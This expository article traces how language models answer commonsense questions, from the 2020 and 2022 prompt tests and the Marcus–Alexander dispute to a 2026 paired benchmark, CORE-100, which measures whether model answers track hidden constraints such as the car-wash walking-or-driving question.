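The 2022 model succeeded on two prompts, down from three for the 2020 model, but the answers taken together suggest that it had improved. The 2020 model predicted disaster whatever went into the glass, so its three successes are no evidence that it had learned that bleach is dangerous. The 2022 model gave different answers for bleach and grape juice. It was wrong about suntan lotion, and one answer per prompt is very little evidence, but only the 2022 answers show any sign of depending on what was in the drink.

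Neither side scored its questions this way. Alexander counted the grape juice answer as fixed without reporting what the same model said about bleach, and Marcus and Davis counted the bleach answer as a success even though the model gave nearly the same one for grape juice. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge* (2021) tested prompted models more systematically, on four multiple-choice benchmarks with thousands of questions about physical and social situations. It concluded that the models of the time could not reach human-level common sense without surface cues or task-specific training, and that making them larger helped only marginally.

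### A paired test of current models

Current models correctly answer the prompts on the 2020 lists. Marcus conceded in a December 2024 reply, quoted by Mind Matters (2024), that language models could now answer the specific examples he and Davis had published. He added that the examples were presumably in the training data by then, and that the general weaknesses had not been robustly solved.

A new question of the same kind spread on social media in February 2026: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. In a follow-up test of 53 models, only five consistently answered correctly. Such questions have a hidden constraint, an unstated fact that overrules the obvious cue, in this case the short distance.

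Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested such questions in pairs, which neither Alexander nor Marcus had done. They pointed out that a model that always recommends driving would also answer "drive". If the person is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, a model that understands the situation should switch to "walk".

Their benchmark, CORE-100, has 100 pairs of everyday scenarios. The two versions differ by a small edit that reverses the right answer. Changing "couch" to "lamp", for example, turns something too heavy to carry into something a person can carry. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a scenario only if at least four agreed on the answer and two further reviewers found that only the intended fact had changed. They then gave each version to ten models seven times. They measured selectivity, the difference between two rates:

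selectivity = P(cautious choice | constraint applies) − P(cautious choice | constraint removed)

Here the cautious choice is the one that the constraint requires, such as driving. A model that always makes it scores 100% on ordinary accuracy and 0 on selectivity. These are some of the results:

| Model | Cautious choice when the constraint applies (correct) | Cautious choice when it is removed (wrong) | Selectivity |
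|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

The best models did about as well as people, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly better. This is a large improvement on the model that predicted death by grape juice. But the human score is slightly inflated, because the same people's judgments decided which questions to keep. All ten models were more likely to apply a constraint that wasn't there than to miss one that was. There was no scenario in which Claude Opus 4.6 missed the constraint on most of its seven attempts, but in 19 of the 100 scenarios it usually made the cautious choice in both versions. It would have ranked first on a test like Alexander's or Marcus's, with only the first version of each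 question, but it came fourth when scored on both versions.

Li and colleagues also tested the car wash question on seven models whose internal probabilities they could read. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the results with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense over short distances. If a model's answer reflected the fact that the car must be at the car wash, distance would not affect it. In every model, the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both trips, and the car wash only shifted the whole curve towards driving. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the right answer at every distance, but only because it had little preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

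The study is also relevant to Gwern's claim that the right prompt can reveal what a model knows. Li and colleagues tested four models with three prompts meant to help, including one that asked the model to list the conditions for reaching its goal. On an earlier set of questions without carefully matched pairs, that prompt had raised the share of questions GPT-5.4 answered correctly every time from 65.8% to 74.8%. On the matched pairs, the prompt left GPT-5.4's accuracy unchanged where the constraint applied and made the model more likely to apply constraints that were absent. Only one of the twelve combinations of prompt and model reliably improved selectivity, by 0.04. A rewording that fixes a list of failures may therefore just push the model towards the answer that the list requires.

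Pairs also have limits, because a model could pass the couch and lamp pair by associating couches with vans, without taking weight into account. Li and colleagues therefore claimed only that selectivity measures whether an answer tracks the constraint, not how the model arrives at it.

The original failure was still common in the July 2026 versions they tested. On questions where an object must be at the destination, the ten models together chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for every other kind of constraint. GPT-5.4 scored 47%. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car, the models correctly chose driving only 46% of the time on average.
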